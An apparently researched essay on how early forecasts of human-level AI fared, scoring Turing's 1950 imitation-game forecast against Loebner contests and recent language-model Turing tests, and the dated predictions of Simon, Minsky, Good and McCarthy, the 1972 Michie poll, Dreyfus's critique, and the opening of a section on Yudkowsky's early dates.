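# Early forecasts of when general AI would arrive, and what their failure shows

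## What counts as a forecast of general AI, and when has one failed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people do by thinking. Since the field took shape in the 1950s, some researchers have forecast that machines would match the human mind within a few years or a few decades, and the early dates passed long ago. Sceptics cite the missed forecasts as a sign that the goal is very far off or unreachable. Whether the misses support either conclusion depends first on what each forecaster said, which retellings often change.

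Human-level AI means a machine that can do about everything a human mind can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means nearly the same thing and is less ambiguous than plain "AI", which now also covers chess programs and spam filters. The singularity is a predicted point after which machines smarter than humans drive technical change. Most people who expect both would put human-level AI earlier, so a date for the singularity is not a date for human-level AI.

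A timeline forecast states when human-level AI will exist. Its lead time is the number of years from when it was made to the date it names, so a forecast made in 1970 for 1980 has a lead time of ten years. A conditional forecast holds only if something else happens first, such as adequate funding.

Scoring a forecast requires identifying the event, the date and any condition. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, ran into practical difficulties when they reduced 95 timeline forecasts to one date each. Some forecasters name a plain event. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that a computer would pass the Turing test, a game of conversation, by 2029, and Armstrong and Sotala thought this needed no clarification. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Omega point" of 2040 is harder to score, because a reader has to work out from his paper what would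 count as one. Other forecasters gave a date only for partial AI, or only for superintelligent AI. Armstrong entered those dates as if they were for human-level AI, because the list held roughly equal numbers of the two kinds. That is tolerable in a statistic but not in scoring a single forecaster, who may have been right about the kind of AI he named.

Forecasters give dates as ranges, loose phrases or odds. "Within thirty years" can mean a deadline or a span, so Armstrong had to judge from the context. He took the midpoint of a range, and where a forecaster gave a year with a 50 per cent likelihood, he took that year. Someone who gives even odds of general AI by 2020 thinks it equally likely not to arrive by then, so a single miss is only weak evidence against them. Conditions are simpler to handle but easy to overlook. A forecast of "ten years, if someone pays for it" doesn't apply if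 nobody pays.

Forecasts that come true on time or early need no label. The rest get one of four verdicts. A forecast has *failed* if its date has passed and the event has not happened. It was *met late* if the event happened after the date. It is *still open* if its date has not yet passed. It is *unscorable* if it has no date, if nobody can tell whether the event has happened, or if it depended on a condition that was never met. A failed forecast can later become one that was met late, as the best-known early forecast in the field did.

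### Turing's forecast of 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about what he called the imitation game. On the usual reading, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each claiming to be the person, and has to pick out the human. Turing believed that in about fifty years people would be able to programme computers with a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> to play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questions.

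The event Turing forecast is a machine that wins at least 30 per cent of five-minute games against an average interrogator. The date is about 2000, and the lead time is fifty years. His storage figure of 10<sup>9</sup> is something like a condition on the forecast. He measured capacity in binary digits, so this is about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the 165,000 digits he gave for the Manchester machine of his day.

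Turing's forecast requires less of a machine than his test does. His criterion, earlier in the paper, was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with a machine as in a parlour version with a man and a woman. An interrogator who cannot tell the players apart will be wrong half the time, but the forecast requires an error rate of only 30 per cent. Later writers blurred this difference or reversed the percentages. Armstrong and Sotala list the forecast as "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000". *Loebner competition to test computers* (1999), a report in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, gave the interrogator only a 30 per cent chance of being right, which would require the machine to seem more human than the human in most games. *Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) gives the forecast as a probability of more than 70 per cent that a computer passes.

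In the same paragraph, Turing also forecast that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This forecast has a date, but it is almost impossible to score because he gave no measure of educated opinion, and at the start of the paper he had called it absurd to settle whether machines think by a Gallup poll.

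Hugh Loebner founded a yearly contest for programs that could pass as human. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* describes its first round, held in Boston in November 1991, which the organisers billed as the first real Turing test. In 2000, the year Turing had named in his forecast, Dartmouth College hosted the contest, with six programs and four people as contestants. According to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), judges were right 91 per cent of the time after five minutes and 93 per cent after fifteen. One question that worked well was what the letter M looks like upside down. Turing had predicted that judges would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes.

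The philosopher James Moor, who organised the event, concluded that the result had disconfirmed the forecast. Moor (2001), in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, added that AI research had no serious competitor in sight. Neither ground is conclusive, because Turing forecast what it would be *possible* to programme, and a small contest that serious researchers stayed out of cannot show that nobody could have done it. Still, nobody had, and most commentators agree with Moor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* records an objection from the philosopher Jack Copeland that "about fifty years" does not mean exactly fifty. This is fair, but it allows only a few extra years, and the forecast was off by about twenty-five.

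Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?* reports that the best program at the 2008 Loebner contest fooled 3 of 12 judges, or 25 per cent. One more judge would have put it past Turing's figure, which mainly shows that twelve judges are too few to establish much. In 2014 some people claimed a pass for Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, a persona that could excuse any mistake it made.

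A careful test came later, in Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), which first circulated in 2025. The participants were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid online workers. In each of the 1,023 games analyzed, an interrogator held two text conversations side by side, one with another participant and one with a program, and after at most five minutes said which was the human. The main programs tested were GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, both large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Each played some games with minimal instructions and others with a "persona" prompt that told it to answer as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o, an older model, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as baselines.

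| Program | Taken for the human, undergraduates | Taken for the human, online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen set the pass mark at 50 per cent, where interrogators do no better than chance, and both models with personas passed by their statistical test. At Turing's 30 per cent, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also pass without the persona when the two groups are combined, though both scored just under 30 per cent with the undergraduates. ELIZA, a program about sixty years old, falls only seven points short. On the Dartmouth newspaper's reversed version of the forecast, GPT-4.5 with its persona would be the only system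 in the table to pass.

ELIZA's score also suggests that the judges matter about as much as the program. The contestants of 2000 were presumably no worse than ELIZA, but they fooled judges far less often. Some of the later interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it did not behave as they expected an AI to, and nobody in 2000 had those expectations. One interrogator doubted that an AI would be so rude.

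Five minutes is not much time, so Jones and Bergen ran a further 396 games of fifteen minutes each. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. Results from tests without a time limit are mixed. GPT-4-Turbo did not pass the three-player version in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025). In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail, then ran 36 games in Finnish, lasting from 30 to 100 minutes. The judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The difference between the two studies' results may be due to the newer model or to the set-up, since the studies differed in both.

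Turing's forecast was *met late*, by about twenty-five years on a lead time of fifty. However, LLaMa-3.1-405B needs far more storage than the 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits Turing named. Its 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour, would fill about four hundred times that capacity even at one binary digit each. If Turing meant that 10<sup>9</sup> digits would be enough, these experiments don't support him. It seems more natural to read the figure as his guess at what the task would require, in which case the guess was far too low but the forecast of the event stands.

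### Why meeting it does not settle the larger matter

A machine that can pass as human in a short typed conversation may be unable to do many other mental tasks that people can do, and human-level AI means doing nearly all of them. In the experiments, GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with the persona prompt and 36 per cent without it. The prompt contained instructions on how to come across and gave the model no new ability to reason. Only 12 per cent of games included the kind of knowledge and reasoning questions Turing had imagined, about chess or arithmetic, and the reasons interrogators gave most often were about writing style. In the Finnish games, judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 assessments and were right in 2.

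Jones and Bergen argue that surface tricks alone could not explain the result, because to win half its games a program has to seem more human than half the people it meets. Even so, they suggest that the game tests humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence. Segersven and Henttonen go somewhat further and treat it as a test of whether a program can pass as a member of one particular social world.

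Philosophers have read the point of Turing's imitation game in three ways, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*: that thinking is just behaving as if one thinks, that success is evidence of whatever goes on in a thinking brain, or that a machine thinks if people in the game react to it as a thinker. The second view, which Moor held, seems the most useful for scoring forecasts because evidence can be weak or strong. A five-minute win against a lay interrogator is weak evidence of human-level AI, while a win over many hours against experts who probe every field would be much stronger. People still dispute whether AGI has arrived, and the published Turing tests cannot settle the question.

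Whether a forecast based on the Turing test has come true depends on the test's rules. Kurzweil's date of 2029 looked clear in 2012, but he does not specify the rules in the sentence Armstrong and Sotala quote. A program passed about four years early under Jones and Bergen's rules, but the forecast is still open under stricter ones.

### Evidence about the forecaster and evidence about the problem

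When a forecast date passes without human-level AI, people tend to conclude both that the forecaster, or that way of forecasting, deserves less trust and that human-level AI is harder than people thought, perhaps too hard for them to build.

If Turing had left the forecast out of his paper, the programs at Dartmouth in 2000 would have been just as poor. Fifty years of work would still have failed to produce a machine that could chat for five minutes, and that failure would be just as much evidence that conversation is difficult. We would lose only the evidence about Turing. A missed forecast adds evidence about the problem to the extent that the forecaster understood it, so a wrong guess adds none. But if an engineer with a detailed and well-tested plan misses her date, something in the problem was harder than the best available understanding allowed for.

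Turing's forecast was closer to a guess. He called his beliefs conjectures and defended them as useful for suggesting research. Later in the paper, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He may also have wanted to change people's attitudes. Copeland's introduction to the paper cites Turing's friend, the logician Robin Gandy, who said that Turing meant it less as philosophy than as propaganda, to make people take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently. We can learn little about how hard the problem is from a number offered for these purposes, whether or not it proves correct.

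There is little evidence about each forecaster. Armstrong and Sotala accept a track record as some evidence that an expert knows what they are talking about, but note that most people who forecast human-level AI never get any feedback. Someone who names one date thirty years ahead will get one result, perhaps after retirement. Forecasters can also overcorrect for a past miss. After watching the programs fail in 2000, Moor said it would be "a long, long time" before one fooled someone after a five-minute conversation. He gave no date, so the remark can't be scored, but a program fooled three judges eight years later.

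For understanding the problem, the cause of a delay matters more than its length. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish *grind*, a known kind of work that needs money and labour, from *insight*, ideas that nobody has had yet. People estimate grind fairly well, if optimistically, and when a project has overrun because of grind, they can make a rough estimate of what remains. A delay caused by missing insight allows no such estimate. Ordinary home computers had reached Turing's storage figure by 2000, but nobody knew how to write the program. A well-informed observer that year could have said with confidence that some idea was lacking, but would have had almost no basis for saying whether it would take five years to find or a hundred.

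## What did the founders of AI predict, and how far off were they?

The best-known early forecasts of human-level AI were made between 1956, when many of the first AI researchers met at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and about 1973. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He concluded that several founders did expect human-level AI within a few decades, but that retellings often exaggerate what they said. Some of the famous forecasts were about something narrower than human-level AI, and the man credited with the boldest one denied making it.

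### Simon's forecasts

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told the Operations Research Society of America, at a banquet in Pittsburgh, that machines could already think, learn and create. In a "visible future", he said, they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Simon had been working with Allen Newell on programs that solved problems using heuristics, or rules of thumb, and they published the talk jointly as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

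He then made four predictions for the next ten years, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) quotes in full in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

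The ten-year deadline applies to the claims about chess, mathematics, music and psychology. The claim about the whole range of human problems is the only one of the five that concerns human-level AI, and it has no date. Later readers tend to merge the dated and undated claims. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), for example, seems to apply the deadline to everything the speakers expected.

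The chess forecast came true thirty years late. According to AGIRecord, an unsigned website that lists such forecasts, the best programs of 1968 were well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997. By 1957 there were already reasons for caution. In 1955 Newell had surveyed the mechanisms a chess program would need and found them so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. The program he then wrote with Simon and J. C. Shaw played legal but poor chess, and a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in October 1960. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes a recollection by someone who had read about the program and laughed at the forecast because they knew too much about chess to believe it.

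People exaggerated a small early success in mathematics. The cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby credited a program by Herbert Gelernter with a new proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof compares a triangle ABC, in which AB equals AC, with itself read in the other order, as ACB. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the two are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that people attributed this proof to Pappus, around AD 300. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long reply from inside the field, Seymour Papert (1968) added that researchers had found the proof in 1956 by working through some rules of Marvin Minsky's by hand, without a program.

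Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. In 1965 Dreyfus called this prediction totally discredited. Gelernter had a working program and was predicting only three years ahead, so his error is evidence that the problem was hard. Computers have since proved new theorems, but decades after Simon's deadline.

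Nobody can score Simon's prediction about music, because he did not say which critics had to accept the music, or how many. Most psychological theories still do not take the form of programs, although a generous reader could interpret his phrase "qualitative statements" very broadly.

Simon's most quoted forecast came in 1960, when he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Taken alone, this predicts both human-level AI and robots by 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything so sweeping, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including work in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face.

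Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity. If a machine is ten times as good as a person at bookkeeping and only twice as good at repairs, more gets done when the machine does the bookkeeping and the person does the repairs, even though the machine is better at both. People would therefore keep a comparative advantage in something even if machines could do every job. Simon made the same distinction, writing that machines would be able to do any work "technologically" and that people would keep certain jobs "economically". He pictured workplaces in which people spent more of their time maintaining the system, which rules out the common reading that he expected human work to disappear by 1980. But his prediction about what machines would be technologically able to do failed.

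### Minsky, Good and McCarthy

Minsky, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was more careful in 1961, when he was 33. "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," he said. This hadn't happened when he died in 2016, but his forecast can't be wrong because he said only that it may happen. By 1967 he was convinced that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain outside the machine's reach, and that "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A generation is usually 25 to 30 years, which gives a date between 1992 and 1997.

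The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good gave more dates than anyone else in the period, and Muehlhauser collected four of his forecasts. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 13 and 30 years, if one was built within the next hundred years at all, which he thought more likely than not. The range ended in 1989, so the forecast can no longer come true, but it will have been wrong about the timing only if such a brain is built by 2059, because otherwise its condition won't have been met.

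Good made a second forecast in 1962. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby could then be built for many times the money, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. People could educate this last machine and ask it to design a better one, and science would advance explosively. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost 10<sup>8.7 ± 1.0</sup> dollars, or roughly $50 million to $5 billion.

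In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. In 1970 he put the date at about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the central date he had given in 1962. The 1962 and 1970 forecasts were for slightly different events, but both were for machines well beyond human level, so by his own reckoning human-level AI should have come slightly earlier than those dates.

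The boldest date appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970. In an article about Shakey, a mobile robot built in California, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months it would teach itself to genius level. Darrach reported that other researchers found the timetable a little wishful and asked for fifteen years.

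Minsky denied the "three to eight years" quotation as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called it made up. His denial alone proves little, because the quotation embarrassed him, but Darrach's article also contains errors that anyone can check. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that the team had been changing computer systems during the visit and had not demonstrated anything. The quoted timeline is also much shorter than the estimate Minsky had published three years earlier. It seems best not to count it as his forecast.

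Minsky later said that he had really agreed at the time with John McCarthy, another founder, who thought an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing this view before 1981. The earliest version he found from McCarthy himself was "five to 500 years", in 1977. McCarthy explained that the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, he thought the missing insight had to come before the grind.

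McCarthy may have learned this caution from his own unmet expectations. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, a goal that was plausible at the time. In 2006, McCarthy said that the Dartmouth workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because AI was harder than the founders had thought.

| Forecaster and year | Event | Date named | Lead time | Verdict |
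|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 10 years | Met late, in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | 10 years | Met late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | 10 years | Unscorable |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most psychological theories are programs or statements about programs | 1967 | 10 years | Failed |
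| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Machines handle the whole range of human problems | "Visible future" | None | Unscorable |
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain, if anyone builds one by 2059 | About 1979 (1972–1989) | 20 years (13–30) | Failed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work that a man can do | 1980 | 20 years | Failed |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence | "Our lifetime" | None fixed | Unscorable |
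| Good, 1962 | Intelligent machines set off explosive progress in science | 1978 | 16 years | Failed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | By 2000 | 35 years | Failed |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI is "substantially solved" | About 1992–1997 | 25–30 years | Failed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 ± 10 | 24 years (14–34) | Failed |
| McCarthy, 1977 | Intelligent machines | 1982–2477 | 5–500 years | Still open |

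Some of these verdicts depend on whether AGI has already arrived, which is disputed. If it has, the verdict on Minsky's forecast from 1967, and perhaps on Good's from 1959, changes to *met late*, though both were still wrong by about thirty years or more. McCarthy's range will probably prove correct, but a range of five centuries is of little use for planning.

### What the rest of the field expected

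We can't infer from a handful of forecasts by Simon, Minsky and Good what their colleagues believed. Most early publications on AI include no forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. Researchers who expected quick success had more reason to publish a date than those who expected a long wait. Because of this selection effect, the published forecasts may be more optimistic than the field was as a whole.

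At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. A 2015 smartphone does arithmetic about 2.9 million times faster than that machine. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who professed no expertise in computers, replied to Minsky, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" McCarthy had already told Pierce that he was too pessimistic, but neither McCarthy nor Minsky persuaded him.

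Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had been at Dartmouth with the optimists, but his views were closer to Pierce's. He thought that recognising patterns or translating languages well might require a different type of computer, one that would be very hard to invent. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He took this to leave perhaps fifteen years for people and computers to think together, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

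The best evidence is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence, which Donald Michie reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). One question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of a human adult. Michie printed the answers only as a graph, and Muehlhauser took the percentages from another publication of the same year.

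| Years until adult human level | Share of respondents | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 | 42% | After 2022 |

The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. The largest group expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years, and they were right, since the fifty years ended in 2022 without it. Before the fifty years were up, Katja Grace (2015) noted in *Michie and overoptimism* that events had not yet refuted almost three quarters of the predictions, a much better record than the founders' own.

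These answers fit poorly with the common story that the whole field expected success within a few years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares them with the public forecasts in the list Armstrong and Sotala used. All six forecasts from before 1980 had lead times below the list's median of 30 years, whereas the median answer in Michie's poll was 50 years. On this evidence, the people who made public statements were considerably more optimistic than their colleagues.

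The poll has weaknesses. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie says little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The respondents probably had no option between 20 and 50 years, so someone who thought 30 had to choose one of those, and nobody seems to have asked how confident they were. The most important weakness is the date, because by 1972 researchers had had fifteen years of disappointments to learn from, and the same people might have answered differently in 1960. The poll shows that most of the field was cautious at the end of the optimistic period, but not whether it was cautious at the beginning. Even in 1972, more than a quarter of respondents expected human-level AI within twenty years.

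Michie gave no date of his own. He wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, and that all one could do was collect subjective opinions.

### Why the optimists were wrong

Simon had a reason for choosing chess. According to a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI researchers believed that whoever found the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour, so the same principles should work elsewhere. The belief had some appeal because people regard good chess players as clever, but plenty of brilliant people play chess badly, and some brilliant players are unexceptional at everything else. Deep Blue disproved the belief in 1997 by winning at chess while being able to do little else. So even if Simon's chess forecast for 1967 had been right, human-level AI would not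 necessarily have followed.

The optimists also took their many successes on small problems as a first step towards general ability. In 1957 the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, proved 38 of 52 theorems taken from a famous work on the foundations of mathematics. Two years later their General Problem Solver could solve the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. Machine translation also began well, with mechanical dictionaries that converted texts word by word. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who surveyed translation research, thought this early progress had misled people. Researchers had solved many problems quickly because they solved the easy ones first, and they came to believe that only a few were left.

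Small successes did not grow into large ones partly because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. Papert gave 30 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a chess position, and 7 for checkers. A program that considers every sequence of *n* moves must examine 30<sup>*n*</sup> sequences in chess and 7<sup>*n*</sup> in checkers. For six moves, that is 729 million in chess and about 118,000 in checkers. In the 1950s and 1960s, Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to play well, while chess programs that used similar ideas on similar machines were hopeless. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion, and it affects planning and theorem proving as much as games.

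Michie describes a puzzle of McCarthy's that shows why faster computers help, but often not enough. If you remove two opposite corners from a chessboard, 62 squares are left. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover them? A program that tries arrangements one by one will get bogged down, and on an 80 by 80 board it could never finish. A person who thinks of the colours sees at once that it can't be done, because opposite corners are the same colour and every domino covers one white square and one black. The hard part is seeing that colour matters, and Michie observed that nobody had written a program that could invent such a way of looking at a problem.

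The optimists also underestimated the difficulty of everyday abilities. Michie pointed out that navigating a room or assembling things by hand feels simple because "every man is a Grandmaster" at these tasks after a lifetime of practice. He thought that sending a robot to the tobacconist's would be much harder than guiding the Apollo spacecraft to the moon. A few equations completely described the world that Apollo's computer dealt with, but the robot would have to cope with blocked stairs, locked doors, bad weather and other people. Michie said that experience of robotics research quickly changed the minds of people who disagreed.

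Language has the same kind of hidden difficulty. Michie borrowed a pair of sentences from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse a group of women a permit to demonstrate "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". Readers know immediately that "they" means the councilmen in the first case and the women in the second, but only because they know a good deal about councils and protests that is not in any dictionary. A forecaster who did not realise how much of this knowledge people use would naturally expect translation to be nearly finished once the dictionary worked.

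### Dreyfus's critique and the field's reply

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired Dreyfus to evaluate the AI programme that Newell and Simon led there. According to Brey (2001), Newell and Simon vigorously criticised his report, and RAND released it in 1965 over their objections. Dreyfus found that game playing, problem solving and translation had all followed the same pattern of dramatic early success on simple tasks and then diminishing returns. Five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation and had mostly learned how complicated language is. Dreyfus wrote that calling this progress towards the goal was like saying that the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards a flight to the moon.

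Dreyfus argued that people avoid the combinatorial explosion by processing information in ways that a step-by-step program cannot. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn, because the rest of the board affects where the player looks. Dreyfus called this fringe consciousness. The player starts "counting out" the possible moves, the part that programs could do, only after "zeroing in" like this.

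People can also tell what is essential in a problem before they start to solve it. Newell, Shaw and Simon gave one of their programs the ability to plan, but they themselves divided its twelve logical operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus argued that a program that had to make this division would need another program to plan the planning, and so on without end. Finally, people tolerate ambiguity. A word's meaning depends on its context, which is made of other words whose meanings depend on it. A reader settles only as much of the meaning as the occasion requires, but a program that has to fix every meaning exactly can't fix one without first fixing the others.

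Dreyfus concluded that digital computers would do well at mechanical association and at formal problems simple enough to calculate, but would make limited progress on harder formal problems such as chess. He thought that handling everyday language, solving ill-defined problems and recognizing varied patterns would require an entirely different kind of computer.

Dreyfus's 1965 report was a good criticism of the programs of the time. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's opponents but changed his mind after reading it. He judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Michie, a leading AI researcher, took a similar view of machine translation in 1973. He called it the graveyard of many well-financed projects, which had failed because they assumed that a machine need not understand the subject of the text. Dreyfus also noted that a computer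 was supposed to be chess champion by 1967, yet no program could play even amateur chess.

That last remark soon caused Dreyfus trouble. While a later paper of his was in press, he played a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, in a game Papert had arranged, and the program beat him soundly. When a newsletter printed the game beside his remark, Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the present and had made no prediction. His protest was partly fair, but he had also written that computers were near the limit of what they could do, and had used the poor state of chess programs as evidence.

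Papert's reply is bad-tempered and in places very good. He argued that Dreyfus would see one method of solving a problem fail and conclude that no method could work. He also argued that Dreyfus held machines to a standard that people don't meet. Dreyfus had said that a program for betting on horses would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person if it left out facts such as a horse's allergy or a jockey's quarrel with the owner. Papert replied that another intelligent person would sometimes do worse too. He also objected that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if the programs had failed because the tasks were too much for the machines, that left open what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do.

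On this point Papert was right. The language models that passed the Turing tests described earlier run on digital computers, and Dreyfus had placed natural language among the tasks he thought such computers were least able to do. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain's physics, but dismissed the idea because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. He did not consider that a program might learn to use language from examples without simulating a brain. Muehlhauser suggests that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed by the methods of the day, with explicit rules written by hand. If so, his conclusion holds up much better, but it applies only to one line of research. Other researchers already had different ideas. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later described one early school that modelled intelligence on problem solving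 and used logic, and another that modelled it on learning and used statistics.

Papert was less convincing on the charge of stagnation. He compared AI to aviation, where the pioneers built whole aeroplanes and their successors worked on specialised problems that an outsider might not recognise as progress. But this can happen in a stuck field as well as a healthy one. He defended Simon well against the accusation of hiding his difficulties, since Newell, Shaw and Simon had called the existing chess programs mediocre in 1963. That honesty does not make Simon's forecast any better, though, and its ten years had run out two months before Papert wrote in January 1968.

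Simon and Dreyfus were arguing about different things. Dreyfus was right that the founders would not reach human-level AI on schedule with their methods, but wrong to infer a limit for all digital computers. He gave no date for his "near" boundary and no way to measure it, so his forecast is as hard to score as Simon's "visible future".

### The quiet years after 1973

By the mid-1970s most researchers had come to think that human-level AI was very difficult. Official reviews encouraged caution, such as Lighthill's (1972) in *Artificial Intelligence*, which had a chapter on past disappointments. Experience did too. When Danny Hillis arrived at MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, he found it growing explosively. When he came back as a graduate student a few years later, the methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems.

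Enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s, but mostly for expert systems, programs that capture the rules a specialist uses in one narrow job. The first commercial success, R1, configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated 40 million dollars a year by 1986. AI grew from an industry of a few million dollars in 1980 to one of billions in 1988, supported by government programmes in Japan, the United States and Britain. Investors were paying for useful products, and few people claimed that such programs would soon amount to general intelligence. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of genuine machine intelligence, but spent most of its length on how hard they found it to write even simple, narrow programs.

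Senior researchers who remembered the 1960s tried to restrain their younger colleagues. Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* that the field had got stuck making ever more exaggerated claims when money was scarce, and he feared that a new fad would end in the same disappointment. At a panel in 1984, Drew McDermott warned of an "AI winter" if expectations rose too high.

Hardly anyone published dates for the arrival of general AI any more. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three by individuals from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the trend in computer hardware to find when computers would match it. Their forecasts had little to do with expert systems.

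## What did Yudkowsky predict in his early writing, and what became of it?

In the 1990s, people without jobs in AI research began to argue on mailing lists about when the singularity would come. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American born in 1979, had joined them by age 17. He later became the best-known defender of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, but in his late teens and early twenties he wanted to build it as soon as possible. For a time he expected to succeed by about 2008.

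Critics of Yudkowsky's present warnings like to quote the dates in his early writing. Some of those dates were forecasts, but others were deadlines he had set himself, or wishes.

### The dates he gave from 1996 to 2001

Yudkowsky took the idea of the singularity from the novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message from 1998, he recalled reading Vinge's remark that the world would one day pass beyond human understanding. He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he wrote the essay "Staring into the Singularity". *Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) announced the essay to the mailing list in November 1996 and gave its provisional meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

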